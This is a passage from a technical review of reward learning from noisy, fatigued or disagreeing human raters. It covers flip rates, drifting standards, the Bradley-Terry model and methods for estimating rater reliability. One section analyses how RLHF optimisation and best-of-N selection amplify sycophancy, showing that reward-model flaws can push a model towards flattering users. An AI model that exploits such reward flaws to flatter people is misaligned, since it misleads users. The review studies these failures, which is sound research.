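Suppose a trainer would choose A over B with probability p, but records the opposite of each choice with flip rate e. A label for A means either that the trainer chose A and recorded it correctly, or that the trainer chose B and slipped. The share of labels for A is therefore

p′ = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = e + (1 − 2e)p

A Bradley-Terry model that ignores flips fits a gap of log(p′/(1 − p′)) between the two scores. With a flip rate of 20%, the results are as follows.

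| True gap | Better behaviour chosen | Better behaviour recorded | Fitted gap | Fitted gap as share of true gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 57% | 0.30 | 59% |
| 1 | 73% | 64% | 0.57 | 57% |
| 2 | 88% | 73% | 0.99 | 49% |
| 4 | 98% | 79% | 1.32 | 33% |

As long as e is below 50%, the better behaviour still gets most of the labels, so the learned reward ranks each pair in the right order. Large gaps shrink more than small ones because, when e is 20%, the better behaviour can get at most 80% of the labels, which limits the learned gap to 1.39.

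The fitted gaps are also no longer additive. If three behaviours score 0, 2 and 4, each neighbouring pair has a fitted gap of 0.99, but a direct comparison of the best and worst gives 1.32 instead of 1.97. No set of scores matches all three comparisons, so the result depends on which pairs people labelled.

This does little harm if the agent only picks the best of several answers, but it can change the best policy when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose a delivery robot can take a safe route, whose outcome is always worth 1 more than staying put, or a shortcut, whose outcome has a 30% chance of being worth 4 more and is otherwise worth the same as staying put. The shortcut is better because it is worth 1.2 more on average. If a trainer with a flip rate of 20% compares each outcome with staying put, the fitted values are 0.57 for the safe route and 0.3 × 1.32 = 0.40 for the shortcut, so the robot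 takes the safe route. If the trainer had compared the two routes instead of their outcomes, the flips would not have changed the order.

Adding up rewards causes the same problem. Five gains of 0.5 total 2.5, which is less than one gain of 4, but the fitted reward values the five gains at 1.5 in total and the single gain at 1.3. Lowering τ, the penalty that keeps a language model close to its starting point, would compensate only if all gaps shrank by the same proportion.

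### Rising standards

When a trainer's standard changes during training, the learned reward can rank a worse behaviour above a better one. For example, a trainer might press "good" for anything above a certain quality and "bad" for everything else, with a threshold of 0.2 early in training and 0.7 late. Early on, the agent's behaviour has quality 0.3 and the trainer approves. Later it reaches 0.6 and the trainer disapproves. A model that assumes the trainer's standard never changes gives the worse behaviour a score of +1 and the better one −1.

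In this example, the learned score depends more on when a behaviour was labelled than on its quality. Behaviour below 0.2 or above 0.7 gets the same label throughout, but anything in between gets "good" early and "bad" late, so its average label is the share of its labels that came early minus the share that came late. If 80% of the labels for the 0.3 behaviour came early and 80% of those for the 0.6 behaviour came late, the learned scores are 0.6 and −0.6, and the worse behaviour scores higher. This reversal is likely because a learning agent tends to produce its worse behaviour first. If the agent had shown each behaviour equally often in both phases, the two would tie at zero.

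A finer scale does not solve the problem. If the trainer's score is the quality minus the threshold, the behaviour with quality 0.3 gets +0.1 early and the one with quality 0.6 gets −0.1 late. The worse behaviour scores higher whenever the threshold has risen by more than the quality.

Side-by-side comparison solves this problem. If c is the threshold at the time, the difference between the two behaviours is (0.6 − c) − (0.3 − c) = 0.3, whatever the value of c. This is a good reason to ask for preference labels when standards are likely to rise, as the virtual dog experiment suggests they do.

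The threshold cancels because it affects both behaviours equally. A change in what the trainer cares about does not. Suppose quality is w × speed + (1 − w) × safety. Clip A scores 0.9 for speed and 0.2 for safety, while clip B scores 0.4 and 0.8. A's lead over B is then

0.5w − 0.6(1 − w)

With w = 0.7, A leads by 0.17. If the trainer later cares more about safety and w falls to 0.3, B leads by 0.27. The science museum visitors who first taught Mario to run and then to collect mushrooms probably changed their weighting in this way. A single reward model fitted to all of a trainer's comparisons blends the old and new weightings. If most of the labels came early, the model mainly reflects the trainer's old priorities.

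### Fatigue as falling sensitivity

A tired trainer may still look for the better clip but notice less of the difference. This lowers the sensitivity β in the extended Bradley-Terry formula, P = σ(β × gap).

Suppose two pairs of clips each have a true reward gap of 1. A fresh trainer with β = 2 picks the better clip in one pair 88% of the time, while a tired trainer with β = 0.2 picks the better clip in the other pair 55% of the time. A model that assumes β = 1 for both trainers fits gaps of 2 and 0.2, so one improvement appears ten times as valuable as the other.

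This can also put behaviours in the wrong order. Suppose A is better than B by 0.5 and C is better than B by 2. If the trainer compares A with B while fresh and C with B while tired, the fitted gaps are 1.0 and 0.4, so the model ranks A above C, although C is much better. A direct comparison of A with C would help correct this.

Shuffling also helps. If the trainer labels the same pair equally often when fresh and when tired, the better clip gets about 72% of the labels and the fitted gap is 0.92, close to the true gap of 1. The match is this close only by coincidence, because of the two values of β used here, but shuffling stops fatigue from affecting mainly the labels for one kind of behaviour. Shuffling is difficult in live training because the agent's best behaviour usually comes last.

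Guessing produces a different pattern from reduced sensitivity. A trainer who guesses on 40% of pairs picks the worse clip about 20% of the time, even on the most obvious pairs. A trainer with β = 0.2 does badly on close pairs but still picks the better clip 98% of the time when the gap is 20. A designer could therefore include a few very obvious pairs to distinguish guessing from reduced sensitivity.

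### Errors that people share

Hiring more raters reduces random error only to the extent that their errors are independent. If n people label the same pair and the correlation between any two people's errors is ρ, their labels are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent labels. With ρ = 0.1, 100 labels are worth about nine. Even a million would be worth fewer than ten, because the formula never exceeds 1/ρ.

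Recruiting raters from many separate groups helps. If 1,000 raters work in five groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group and none between groups, they are equivalent to about 48 independent raters. With the same correlations but 100 groups of ten, they would be equivalent to about 526.

Correlation only makes the average less precise, whereas a bias that raters share shifts it in one direction, however many people take part. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suspect that one possible source of such bias is prolonged stress, which may lead raters to prefer answers that validate a user's feelings immediately and without conditions. If a fraction f of all labels comes from raters in this state, and the state raises the probability of choosing the validating answer by δ, the answer's overall share rises by fδ. With f = 0.2 and δ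 = 0.15, a share of 50% becomes 53%, and the fitted gap rises from zero to 0.12.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose this effect as a hypothesis and describe how to test it, but they have not measured it. Their values for f, δ and ρ are illustrative. Most of the evidence they cite on working conditions concerns content moderators, who screen violent and abusive material, and there is much less about people who compare chatbot answers. The most direct of their five predictions is that a rater's preference for answers that validate the user grows with exposure to distressing content. Testing it would require companies' private records.

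Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's audit plan relies on the models' answers instead. A researcher would give each model 200 prompts, split equally among trauma, loneliness, neutral questions and borderline safety cases, and measure how quickly and strongly the answers validate the user. The pilot would compare three training stages of the open model Tulu 3 8B. However, GPT-4o supplied preference ratings for Tulu's training, so even a positive result would be weak evidence about stressed people. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk describe the pilot as a test of the measuring instrument.

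They also point out a weakness in the usual check on a reward model, which tests whether the model predicts labels held out of training. If the same raters produced those labels, a model that has learned the raters' shared bias will score better than one that has not.

### Pooling people who disagree

Raters can also differ because they want different things. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term hidden context for anything that affects a label but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity, mood or reading of the instructions. The paper proves that a Bradley-Terry model fitted to such labels ranks options by Borda count, a voting rule that here scores each option by its average probability of beating each of the others.

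Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A.

| Answer | Beats A | Beats B | Beats C | Average | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 1.24 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 1.55 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | 0 |

The model ranks B first, although most raters prefer A to either alternative. It predicts that A would beat B 42% of the time, but the true figure is 60%. If the developer removed C, which is nobody's first choice, the model would rank A first. The ranking of two answers can therefore depend on which other answers are in the data set.

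Whether B should win depends on how strongly people feel, which the labels do not record. Suppose A is worth 1 to the majority and 0 to the minority, while B is worth 0.9 to the majority and 1 to the minority. The averages are 0.60 for A and 0.94 for B. If B is instead worth 0.2 to the majority and A is worth 0.8 to the minority, with the other values unchanged, the averages are 0.92 for A and 0.52 for B. Both cases produce the same labels as long as C stays in the same place in each group's ranking. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons alone.

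The main example is a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, but a few users need that information badly. The reward model learns to favour answers that leave it out because each comparison counts the same, whether the rater is mildly bored or cannot afford college. Equal counting can also be a safeguard, since it stops a few people with extreme views from dominating the result.

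Raters can gain by misreporting their preferences. In the table, A's supporters could rank B last instead of second. If slightly more than a third of them did this, B's average would fall below 60% and A would win.

The theorem assumes unlimited labels, pairs drawn evenly from all possible pairs, and a model that can give any option any score. An active learner breaks the second assumption because it chooses which pairs to ask about. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that if the hidden part of each person's judgement is independent random noise with the same distribution for every option, then under mild conditions the learned ranking matches the ranking by average value.

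Noise that is stronger for some pairs than for others can still make the model learn the wrong ranking. Suppose everyone ranks the answers A, B, C, but A's advantage is hard to see. People flip 40% of their labels when A is one of the options and none when they compare B with C. The labels then match those in the table, and the model ranks B first although everyone prefers A.

Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* by replacing the usual logarithmic penalty for mispredicting a label with one that levels off. The usual penalty for a label that contradicts a fitted gap of 10 is about 10, whereas theirs never exceeds 2 for any label. They prove that the best-fitting reward is the same with or without flips, even if the flip rate varies between pairs, provided it is always below 50%. In the example, the reward fitted with their penalty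 ranks A first.

The proof covers the limiting case in which the rule counts only how many pairs a reward puts in the wrong order. It therefore doesn't establish the size of the gaps, so the delivery robot could still choose the wrong route. The rule would also rank A first if the 40% of labels against A reflected a real difference of opinion.

### Theorems about wrong models of people

Several more general theorems concern inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from a person's actions rather than their judgements. They are also relevant to preference labels, because choosing between two clips is an action.

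*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person by a reward and a planner, the procedure that turns the reward into behaviour. It shows that any reward is compatible with any behaviour, given a suitable planner. Someone who walks to work every day may like arriving and plan well, may hate arriving and always choose what they hate most, or may care about nothing and walk there out of habit.

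The same ambiguity arises when some labels are flipped. A flip rate of 20% produces exactly the same labels as a flip rate of 80% combined with the opposite preferences. Repeating questions can't resolve this, because trainers agree with themselves equally often in both cases.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists often do, does not resolve this ambiguity. The reversed explanation is about as simple as the sensible one, and explanations that ignore the person's goals are simpler still. Their argument depends on what counts as a reasonable language for measuring simplicity, and they call some of their results semi-formal. It helps to assume something that observation alone cannot supply, such as that people usually choose what they prefer. Every practical reward model already makes this assumption, which is reasonable, but designers should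 not expect the labels to confirm it.

A designer usually has a roughly correct model of the trainer and wants to know how much the remaining error matters. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) give a pessimistic and an optimistic answer in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. The pessimistic answer is that an arbitrarily small difference between real and assumed behaviour can produce a very large error in the inferred reward. Their proof uses a hypothetical person who departs from the model at exactly the actions in the data set, which is unlikely to happen by accident.

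In the optimistic answer, the average squared error in the reward's parameters is at most a constant times the average difference between real and assumed behaviour. This requires strong log-concavity, which roughly means that raising the reward of chocolate never makes a person more likely to choose vanilla, and that the probabilities change smoothly enough. Hong and colleagues tested this in simulated tasks and with recordings of ten people landing a simulated spacecraft. The closer the assumed model came to the people's actual behaviour, the smaller the error in the inferred reward.

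With a constant flip rate of 20%, the probability of choosing the worse clip levels off at 20% instead of continuing to fall as the gap grows. This violates the log-concavity condition once the gap exceeds about 0.7, so the guarantee as stated does not cover a trainer who makes ordinary slips. The theorem also assumes that only one reward fits the data best.

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) examines which errors in the model of a person are harmless. It assumes that people choose actions with probabilities proportional to exp(β × value), which for two options is the Bradley-Terry formula. If β is wrong, the inferred reward still ranks all policies correctly. No other error in the model of the person has this property. As Xing found for preference labels, β must still be the same for every choice, so the result does not cover a trainer whose sensitivity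 falls during the session. If the designer only needs the optimal policy, it is enough that in every situation the person chooses the best action more often than any other.

In a sequel, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measure how far the learned reward can be from the true one. Their distance runs from 0 to 1 and is zero only when two rewards rank all policies identically. They prove that if the algorithm assumes even a slightly wrong discount factor, or is slightly wrong about how actions change the environment, there is no guarantee that the distance will be below 0.5.

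Skalse and Abate also criticise Hong and colleagues for measuring error by the difference between parameters. A reward that scores two options 0.01 and 0 is very close to one that scores them 0 and 0.01, but the two rank the options in opposite order. Skalse and Abate's own results are worst cases over all possible rewards, though, and a designer who knows that the true reward depends on only a few features may be able to rule those cases out. The theorems justify checking a learned reward carefully, but they do not predict how large the error will be with a typical trainer.

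### When known irrationality helps

People's preferences can be easier to infer when they act irrationally, if the algorithm accounts for the irrationality. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a driver approaching slower traffic. A driver who plans well merges into the same gap whether or not they like high speeds. A short-sighted driver overtakes if they like speed and stays in lane if they don't, so their choice reveals their preference. In the paper's simulation, drivers who planned three steps ahead revealed about half of the information needed to identify their preferences, while those who planned seven steps ahead revealed almost none.

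Noise in preference labels works in a similar way, by revealing how much better one clip is than the other. A trainer with β = 1 picks the better clip 52% of the time when the gap in reward is 0.1 and almost always when it is 10. A trainer who never errs picks the better clip every time in both cases, so the labels reveal only the order.

A rising standard could also help. With a fixed threshold of 0.2, behaviours of quality 0.3 and 0.6 are always labelled "good", so no number of labels can show which is better. If the threshold rises gradually to 0.7 and the algorithm always knows its current value, it can infer a behaviour's quality from when the label changes from "good" to "bad".

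This depends on knowing how the person is biased. When Chan and colleagues had the algorithm assume ordinary random noise in people who were actually systematically biased, its conclusions were sometimes worse than if it had ignored their behaviour. Knowing the type of bias but not its exact strength was often enough to do much better. The people were all simulated, mostly in environments with ten states or a small grid, and each had a single bias. Real trainers may have several biases and change between them.

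### How optimisation magnifies errors

A small error in a reward model can become a large error in behaviour. In the standard objective for language models, the ideal policy multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(r/τ), where r is the answer's learned score, and rescales the results to add up to 1. An error of Δr in the difference between two answers' scores therefore multiplies the odds between them by exp(Δr/τ).

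Take the gap of 0.12 from Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's illustration, and suppose the model originally gives two equally good answers equally often.

| Penalty τ | Odds multiplied by | Share of the favoured answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.13 | 53% |
| 0.1 | 3.3 | 77% |
| 0.05 | 11 | 92% |

A shift of three percentage points in the labels becomes a shift of up to 42 points in the answers. The effect of uneven fatigue grows in the same way. With τ = 0.5, the policy chooses the better behaviour 98% of the time for the pair with a fitted gap of 2 and 60% of the time for the pair with a fitted gap of 0.2, although the true gaps are equal.

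Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when a type of answer becomes more common. They study answers that agree with a user's false belief, but the result is general. The change in how often a model shows a behaviour is proportional to the covariance, across its original answers, between showing the behaviour and exp(r/τ). When optimisation is weak, the behaviour becomes more common if answers that show it score higher on average than answers that don't. The effect is small if the original model almost always or almost never shows the behaviour, because its answers then vary little in that respect. In experiments with several models, Shapira and colleagues found that such gaps in reward were common and changed the models' behaviour.

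Stronger optimisation gives more weight to the highest scores. Suppose half of a model's answers flatter the user. The honest answers all score 1. Of the flattering answers, 90% score 0, but a flaw in the reward model gives the other 10% a score of 3. Flattering answers average only 0.3, so weak optimisation (τ = 2) reduces their share from 50% to 45%. Stronger optimisation increases it to 52% at τ = 1 and 85% at τ = 0.5. A developer who tested only weak optimisation would conclude that training reduces flattery.

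The same thing happens if the developer keeps the original model, generates N answers and returns the one with the highest score. The returned answer is flattering 30% of the time when N is 2, 56% when N is 16 and 96% when N is 64.

Even independent random errors cause problems at this stage. Suppose there are too few labels to determine the scores exactly, and the scores of 100 equally good answers have normally distributed errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The highest-scoring answer is then overrated by 2.5 on average, compared with 1.5 if there are only ten answers. Searching through more answers therefore tends to select one that the reward model overrates by more.

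## Trials of methods that allow for unreliable trainers

Training can magnify small errors in a learned reward, so designers have good reason to allow for unreliable feedback before the agent starts to optimise. Most methods estimate how often each trainer is wrong and weight their labels accordingly. A few are designed to track changes in a trainer's reliability. Designers can also prevent some errors by changing how trainers work, for example by giving them breaks.

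### Policy shaping

Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013), in *Policy Shaping*, treat feedback as evidence about which action is right, not as a reward to collect. They assume that the trainer knows the right action but that each label is correct only with probability C, which they call consistency. In the terms used so far, C is one minus the flip rate. If an action has received d more "right" labels than "wrong" ones, and the odds were even to begin with, then

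P(action is right) = C^d / (C^d + (1 − C)^d)

With d = 2, this probability is 94% for a trainer with C = 0.8 and 69% for one with C = 0.6. With C = 0.5, the labels are random, and the probability stays at 50% however many the trainer gives.

The agent also learns from the task's own reward, and it multiplies the probabilities based on that reward by those based on the trainer's feedback. Suppose it can go left or right, and it estimates from its own experience a 70% chance that left is better. A trainer with C = 0.8 has twice labelled going right as correct, which on its own implies a 94% chance that right is better. The products are 0.7 × 0.06 for left and 0.3 × 0.94 for right, so the agent goes right 87% of the time.

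Griffith and colleagues used a simulated trainer to compare policy shaping with the older method of adding feedback to the game's reward, on small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger. On their scale, 0 is the score of the same agent without feedback and 1 is the maximum. With perfect feedback after every action, policy shaping scored 0.77 in Pac-Man and 0.45 in Frogger, while the older method scored 0.54 and 0.11. With feedback on half the actions, 80% of it correct, policy shaping scored 0.13 and 0.22, and the older method 0.17 and 0.05. Policy shaping therefore had a clear advantage with imperfect feedback only in Frogger.

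One of two harder tests used a trainer who was right only 55% of the time, and the other used a trainer who was always right but gave no feedback after 90% of actions. Policy shaping scored about 0.2 in one test and about zero in the other, but the published table is inconsistent about which score belongs to which trainer. The score near zero probably belongs to the inaccurate trainer, because some rival methods did far worse in that test than they would have with no feedback, and rare but perfect feedback could hardly cause that.

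Cederborg and colleagues tested the method with 26 volunteers, who judged Pac-Man videos. The researchers set C to 0.7 for everyone, and the agents learned faster with feedback than without it. The researchers evaluated each action separately, which allowed for several good moves in the same position, whereas Griffith and colleagues had assumed only one. Cederborg and colleagues also point out that someone who misjudges a move once may well misjudge it the same way again, so four labels from one person deserve less confidence than the 97% that the formula gives for d = 4 and C = 0.7.

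### Estimating consistency during training

A designer seldom knows C in advance. Yamagata, McConville and Santos-Rodríguez (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills*, estimate it for each trainer while the agent learns. The program first uses the game's rewards and the labels so far to calculate the probability that an action is the best one. It then counts how many of the trainer's labels fit. For example, suppose a trainer has called an action right three times and wrong once, and the program is 90% sure that the action is best. The estimate of C for that action is

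(0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1) / 4 = 0.7

The program repeats the two steps until the numbers stabilize, then averages over the actions the agent has encountered. Evidence loses 2% of its weight at each update, or half after about 34 updates, so the estimate can adjust when a trainer becomes more or less careful.

In tests with eight simulated trainers, whose consistency (C) ranged from 0.2 to 0.9, the estimates of C approached the true values. A trainer with C = 0.2 was as useful as one with C = 0.8, because the program learned to invert that trainer's feedback. When the program instead assumed that C was 0.8, such trainers severely harmed learning.

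The game's own reward makes this possible. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument implies that, without this reward, the program could not distinguish a trainer who is usually wrong from one with the opposite goal.

Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2025), in *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning*, added a step in which the program, after each attempt, requests labels only for the actions it is least sure about. The program also keeps a range of plausible values for each trainer's consistency, which matters when a trainer has given only a few labels. Agents learned faster in most tasks, which included three games and a simulator of blood glucose in type 1 diabetes. The trainers were again simulated, and each was as accurate on hard questions as on easy ones, but people may be less reliable on the actions that the program is unsure about.

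### Working out who is right from who agrees

A program can estimate several trainers' error rates from how often they agree, even without a programmed reward. Dawid and Skene published the standard method in 1979. It alternates between calculating the probability of each possible true label from everyone's current error rates and recalculating the error rates from those probabilities. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) sets out these steps for cases where language models do the labelling. The full method gives each person a separate error rate for each kind of mistake, such as calling bad behaviour good.

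Suppose Ana judges 90% of pairs correctly, while Ben and Carl each judge 60% correctly. Ana prefers clip A, and Ben and Carl prefer clip B. A majority vote would pick B. The probability of these three answers is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144 if A is better and 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036 if B is better, so there is an 80% chance that A is better.

The program can discover that Ana is the accurate one without an answer key. If two people with accuracies p and q make independent errors, then

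2 × (agreement between them) − 1 = (2p − 1)(2q − 1)

Ana agrees with each of the others on 58% of pairs, and Ben and Carl agree with each other on 52%. The program can recover the accuracies of 90%, 60% and 60% from those three figures, but it needs a built-in assumption that people are usually right, because accuracies of 10%, 40% and 40% would produce the same figures.

The estimates need a lot of data. With 100 shared pairs, each agreement rate has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, which could easily hide the difference between 58% and 52%. The trainers' errors also have to be independent. If Ben and Carl share a bias towards longer clips, they will agree more often and look more accurate than they are.

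A trainer who is given the hardest pairs will also look careless. An extension called GLAD assigns an ability to each person and an easiness to each item, and models the probability of a correct label as σ(ability × easiness). This has the same form as the Bradley-Terry formula with a reliability parameter, with easiness replacing the gap in score. A person with ability 2 is right 88% of the time on an item with easiness 1, but 55% of the time when easiness is 0.1. Liu and colleagues note that such models still use the same number for a person in every context. A single number can't show that someone is a good judge of tone but a poor judge of computer code.

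For reward learning, *Crowd-PrefRL* (Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern, 2024) uses a quicker calculation based on the same patterns of agreement. It weights each person's vote roughly in proportion to 2p − 1, so Ana's vote counts four times as much as Ben's and outweighs Ben's and Carl's together. Chhan and colleagues simulated crowds of 7, 11 and 15 people, most of whom were wrong 15% to 40% of the time. The weighted vote beat a simple majority mainly when accuracy varied widely within the crowd. Agents trained on the weighted votes usually did better too, although the researchers averaged only the middle six of ten runs.

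Every simulated person labelled every pair, so a crowd of 15 gives each pair 15 labels. This may not be the best use of those labels, because they could instead cover 15 different pairs.

### Trusting, ignoring or inverting a trainer

Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, avoid repeated labels. Each trainer k has a trust value α_k, and the reward model and the trust values are fitted together to

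P(trainer k prefers A to B) = σ(α_k × (R(A) − R(B)))

Trust in a trainer grows if their labels agree with the current reward model, moves towards zero if the labels seem unrelated to it, and becomes negative if they usually contradict it. The program reverses the labels of trainers with negative trust, so these trainers still contribute. Since all the trainers share one reward model, the method can compare people who have never labelled the same pair.

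Reversing the signs of every trust value and the whole reward leaves all the predictions unchanged. The researchers therefore start the reward model at zero and trust all trainers equally, so the first update follows the majority. With three reliable simulated trainers and one whose feedback was systematically reversed, the program found the right direction in all 200 runs. With one reliable trainer and three reversed ones, it found the wrong direction every time. Starting from a large random reward cut the success rate with three reliable trainers from 100% to 36%.

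In four simulated robot tasks, the method also produced better agents than PEBBLE and two methods that look for individual bad labels. Those two methods were not designed for trainers who are consistently wrong. Such trainers may also be rare. A person might confuse the two keys for a whole session, but the errors in the human experiments were mostly delays, slips and drift. When a simulated trainer reversed its labels only some of the time, the program mostly ignored that trainer's labels instead of inverting them.

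Researchers have applied similar ideas to language models. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) alternates between estimating each annotator's reliability and estimating the hidden correct preference, then gives more weight to labels that fit these estimates. *Users as Annotators* (2025) applies the same kind of alternating estimation to people who compare two chatbot answers during ordinary use.

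*PEBS* (2026) argues that a pooled reward model fits an average rater who may match no actual person. It uses partial pooling, which pulls each person's estimate towards the group's average, most strongly for people who have given few labels. In a simple version, a person with n labels gets a weight of n/(n + 50) on their own data, and the group's average gets the rest. Someone's own data would get a weight of 29% if they had given 20 labels and 91% if they had given 500. Partial pooling would suit a community like Cobot's, where most trainers gave feedback 20 times or fewer.

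### When a minority looks unreliable

The method in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* explicitly assumes that one true preference exists. When people want different things, a program built on this assumption can misclassify a minority opinion as carelessness.

Suppose Dina honestly disagrees with the majority about 40% of pairs, while Ed shares the majority's view but guesses 80% of the time. Both match the majority on 60% of pairs, so a program that weights trainers only by agreement with the majority gives them the same low weight. If the questions were repeated, Dina would give the same answer nearly every time, whereas Ed would agree with himself on only about 52% of repeats. Someone who had misread the instructions could be as consistent as Dina, though, so the designer would still have to ask her why she disagreed.

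Inverting labels can hurt a minority more than ignoring those labels would. If three trainers want a fast robot and one wants a careful one, and the clips mostly trade speed against care, the fourth trainer may end up with negative trust. Each of that trainer's votes for care would then count as a vote for speed.

Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) measured this problem in a simulation in *NUTMEG*. They simulated 150 annotators, 80% in a majority and 20% in a minority, and 500 items with five labels each. The two groups held opposite views on some items, and annotators sometimes answered at random. As the share of divisive items grew, Dawid and Skene's method and four others, including a simple majority vote, remained accurate about the majority's views but became less accurate about the minority's.

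NUTMEG estimates a separate true label for each group and a single probability that each person is answering carefully. Its estimates of how carefully each person answered had a correlation of 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE, a similar method that ignores groups. In tests with real annotations of text, models trained on NUTMEG's output made better predictions than models trained on the output of older methods.

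The designer has to know which group each person belongs to, and the method assumes that careful people within a group always agree. Minority labels can also be scarce. With five labels per item and a minority of 20%, about a third of items have none. Chhan and colleagues try to find groups from the labels alone by looking for people who disagree with the majority on the same questions, but they have demonstrated this only in simulation.

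*Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) warns that weighting annotators to predict the majority's label could marginalise minorities even more than a simple vote does. *The Consensus Trap* (2026) argues that a project can achieve high agreement scores only by removing divergent annotators or labels. That claim seems too strong, because clearer instructions can also raise agreement. But dropping annotators for disagreeing with others will raise the agreement score whether or not the remaining labels are better.

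### Rating classes that can split and merge

The methods so far mostly treat a trainer's reliability as fixed. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) introduced R4, a method that allows the rating scale to change during training. R4 takes one clip from each rating class, ranks the clips by the reward model's predictions, and compares the ranks with the ratings. Suppose three clips have ratings of 1, 2 and 0, but the model ranks them 0, 2 and 1. The mean squared error is (1 + 0 + 1)/3, or 0.67, and training adjusts the reward model to reduce it. R4 uses a smoothed version of the ranks, so that a small change in the predicted rewards produces a small change in the error.

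White and colleagues' earlier rating method needs numerical boundaries between classes and pushes all the clips in a class towards the same score. R4 needs only the order of the classes, so the number of classes can change. In the simulations, the program used several narrow classes to separate levels of poor behaviour early in training. As the agent improved, it merged these into one low class and added new classes at the top. R4 matched or beat the other rating and preference methods in all six tasks.

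This handles a scale that becomes too coarse or too fine, but not a change in how the trainer judges the same behaviour. If a trainer's standard rises, R4 can still learn to rank a worse clip above a better one. The experiments with simulated ratings did not test this, because those ratings came from the task's coded reward. R4's theoretical guarantee of finding exactly the rewards consistent with the ratings also assumes that the ratings contain no noise.

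Kharyal and colleagues tested R4 with eight people, who each gave 100 ratings in one or both of two simulated robot tasks. They could choose the number of rating classes, and their choices ranged from 4 to 12. They often gave different ratings to clips with similar coded rewards. Agents trained with R4 learned faster and reached higher scores than agents trained on the same ratings with White and colleagues' method (p < 0.006). The participants rated the workload at 2.05 on a scale from 1 to 7, but the study didn't compare this with the workload of any other type of feedback.

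The study is good evidence that R4 can handle the varied ways people use a rating scale. It doesn't test whether R4 can handle standards that shift during training, because participants rated a fixed set of clips and didn't watch an agent improve. The study was small, but many methods have had less testing with people. Kharyal and colleagues cite a review covering preference-based methods published between 2012 and 2024, which found that researchers had tested fewer than half of the methods on anyone but themselves.

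### Following a trainer who changes

If standards change, a simple response is to give old labels less weight. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2024) does this for direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on preference labels without a separate reward model. A label from time t has a weight of γ^(T − t − 1), where T is the present and γ is slightly below 1. With γ = 0.95, a label loses half its weight in about 14 time steps. The method allows preferences to change suddenly or gradually, but assumes that the total change is limited.

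Son and colleagues created drift by labelling part of a data set with one reward model and the rest with another, or by switching between the recorded opinions of different groups. Their method did clearly better than ordinary training when preferences had changed, and about as well when they had not. They did not test it on people whose preferences had changed.

The method was designed for shifts in public opinion or knowledge, where the latest labels are the most relevant. With fatigue, the latest labels are the least reliable. Suppose a trainer labels 800 pairs carefully and then guesses on the last 200, and the weight of a label halves every 200 pairs. The guesses make up a fifth of the labels but get 52% of the total weight. In live training, the early labels may also be the only ones that cover bad behaviour, so discounting them may lead the reward model to stop penalising that behaviour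 and the agent to return to it.

*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) describes a program that either classifies an image itself or passes it to a person. The program estimates the person's current accuracy from how far into the session they are and whether their recent answers were right, and passes on fewer images when that estimate falls.

The researchers looked for realistic drift in CIFAR-10H, a data set in which 2,571 online workers each sorted 200 images into ten categories, such as cat or truck. Average accuracy was 94.9%. Only 18 workers' accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points between the first and second halves of their session. Chance would produce a drop that large in one or two workers if everyone were about 95% accurate, and in more if some were less accurate. Severe fatigue therefore seems rare over 200 easy images, although smaller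 declines could be common.

Mou and colleagues based their simulated experts on three of the 18 workers. One was nearly perfect for about 120 images and then deteriorated sharply, another had a brief lapse and recovered, and the third improved before declining. Compared with a program that did not account for time, the new method raised overall accuracy from 90.4% to 93.7% with the first expert, and by about two points and one point with the others. The gains were similar when the researchers replayed the workers' real answers, but the smallest was not statistically significant.

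Most of the improvement came from learning each worker's pattern in advance. Withholding all information about whether recent answers were right worsened the result by less than half a percentage point. A designer has no such pattern for a new trainer, and no answer key to show whether a preference label is right. To adapt this approach to reward learning, the designer would have to mix in pairs with an obvious answer or repeat some questions. The adapted approach still would not distinguish tiredness from a change in the trainer's standard. COACH tolerates such a change as long as the shift is the same for every action.

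### What hidden repeats cost

Nine of the 18 workers passed the data set's official attention checks, so such checks can miss people whose work gets much worse. A designer can instead use hidden repeats, which need no answer key, and look for fatigue by comparing self-agreement in the first and second halves of a session. Both showings of an item should fall in the same half, because otherwise a change of standard between the halves would also lower agreement.

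If self-agreement falls from a₁ to a₂, the number of repeats needed in each half is about

7.85 × [a₁(1 − a₁) + a₂(1 − a₂)] / (a₁ − a₂)²

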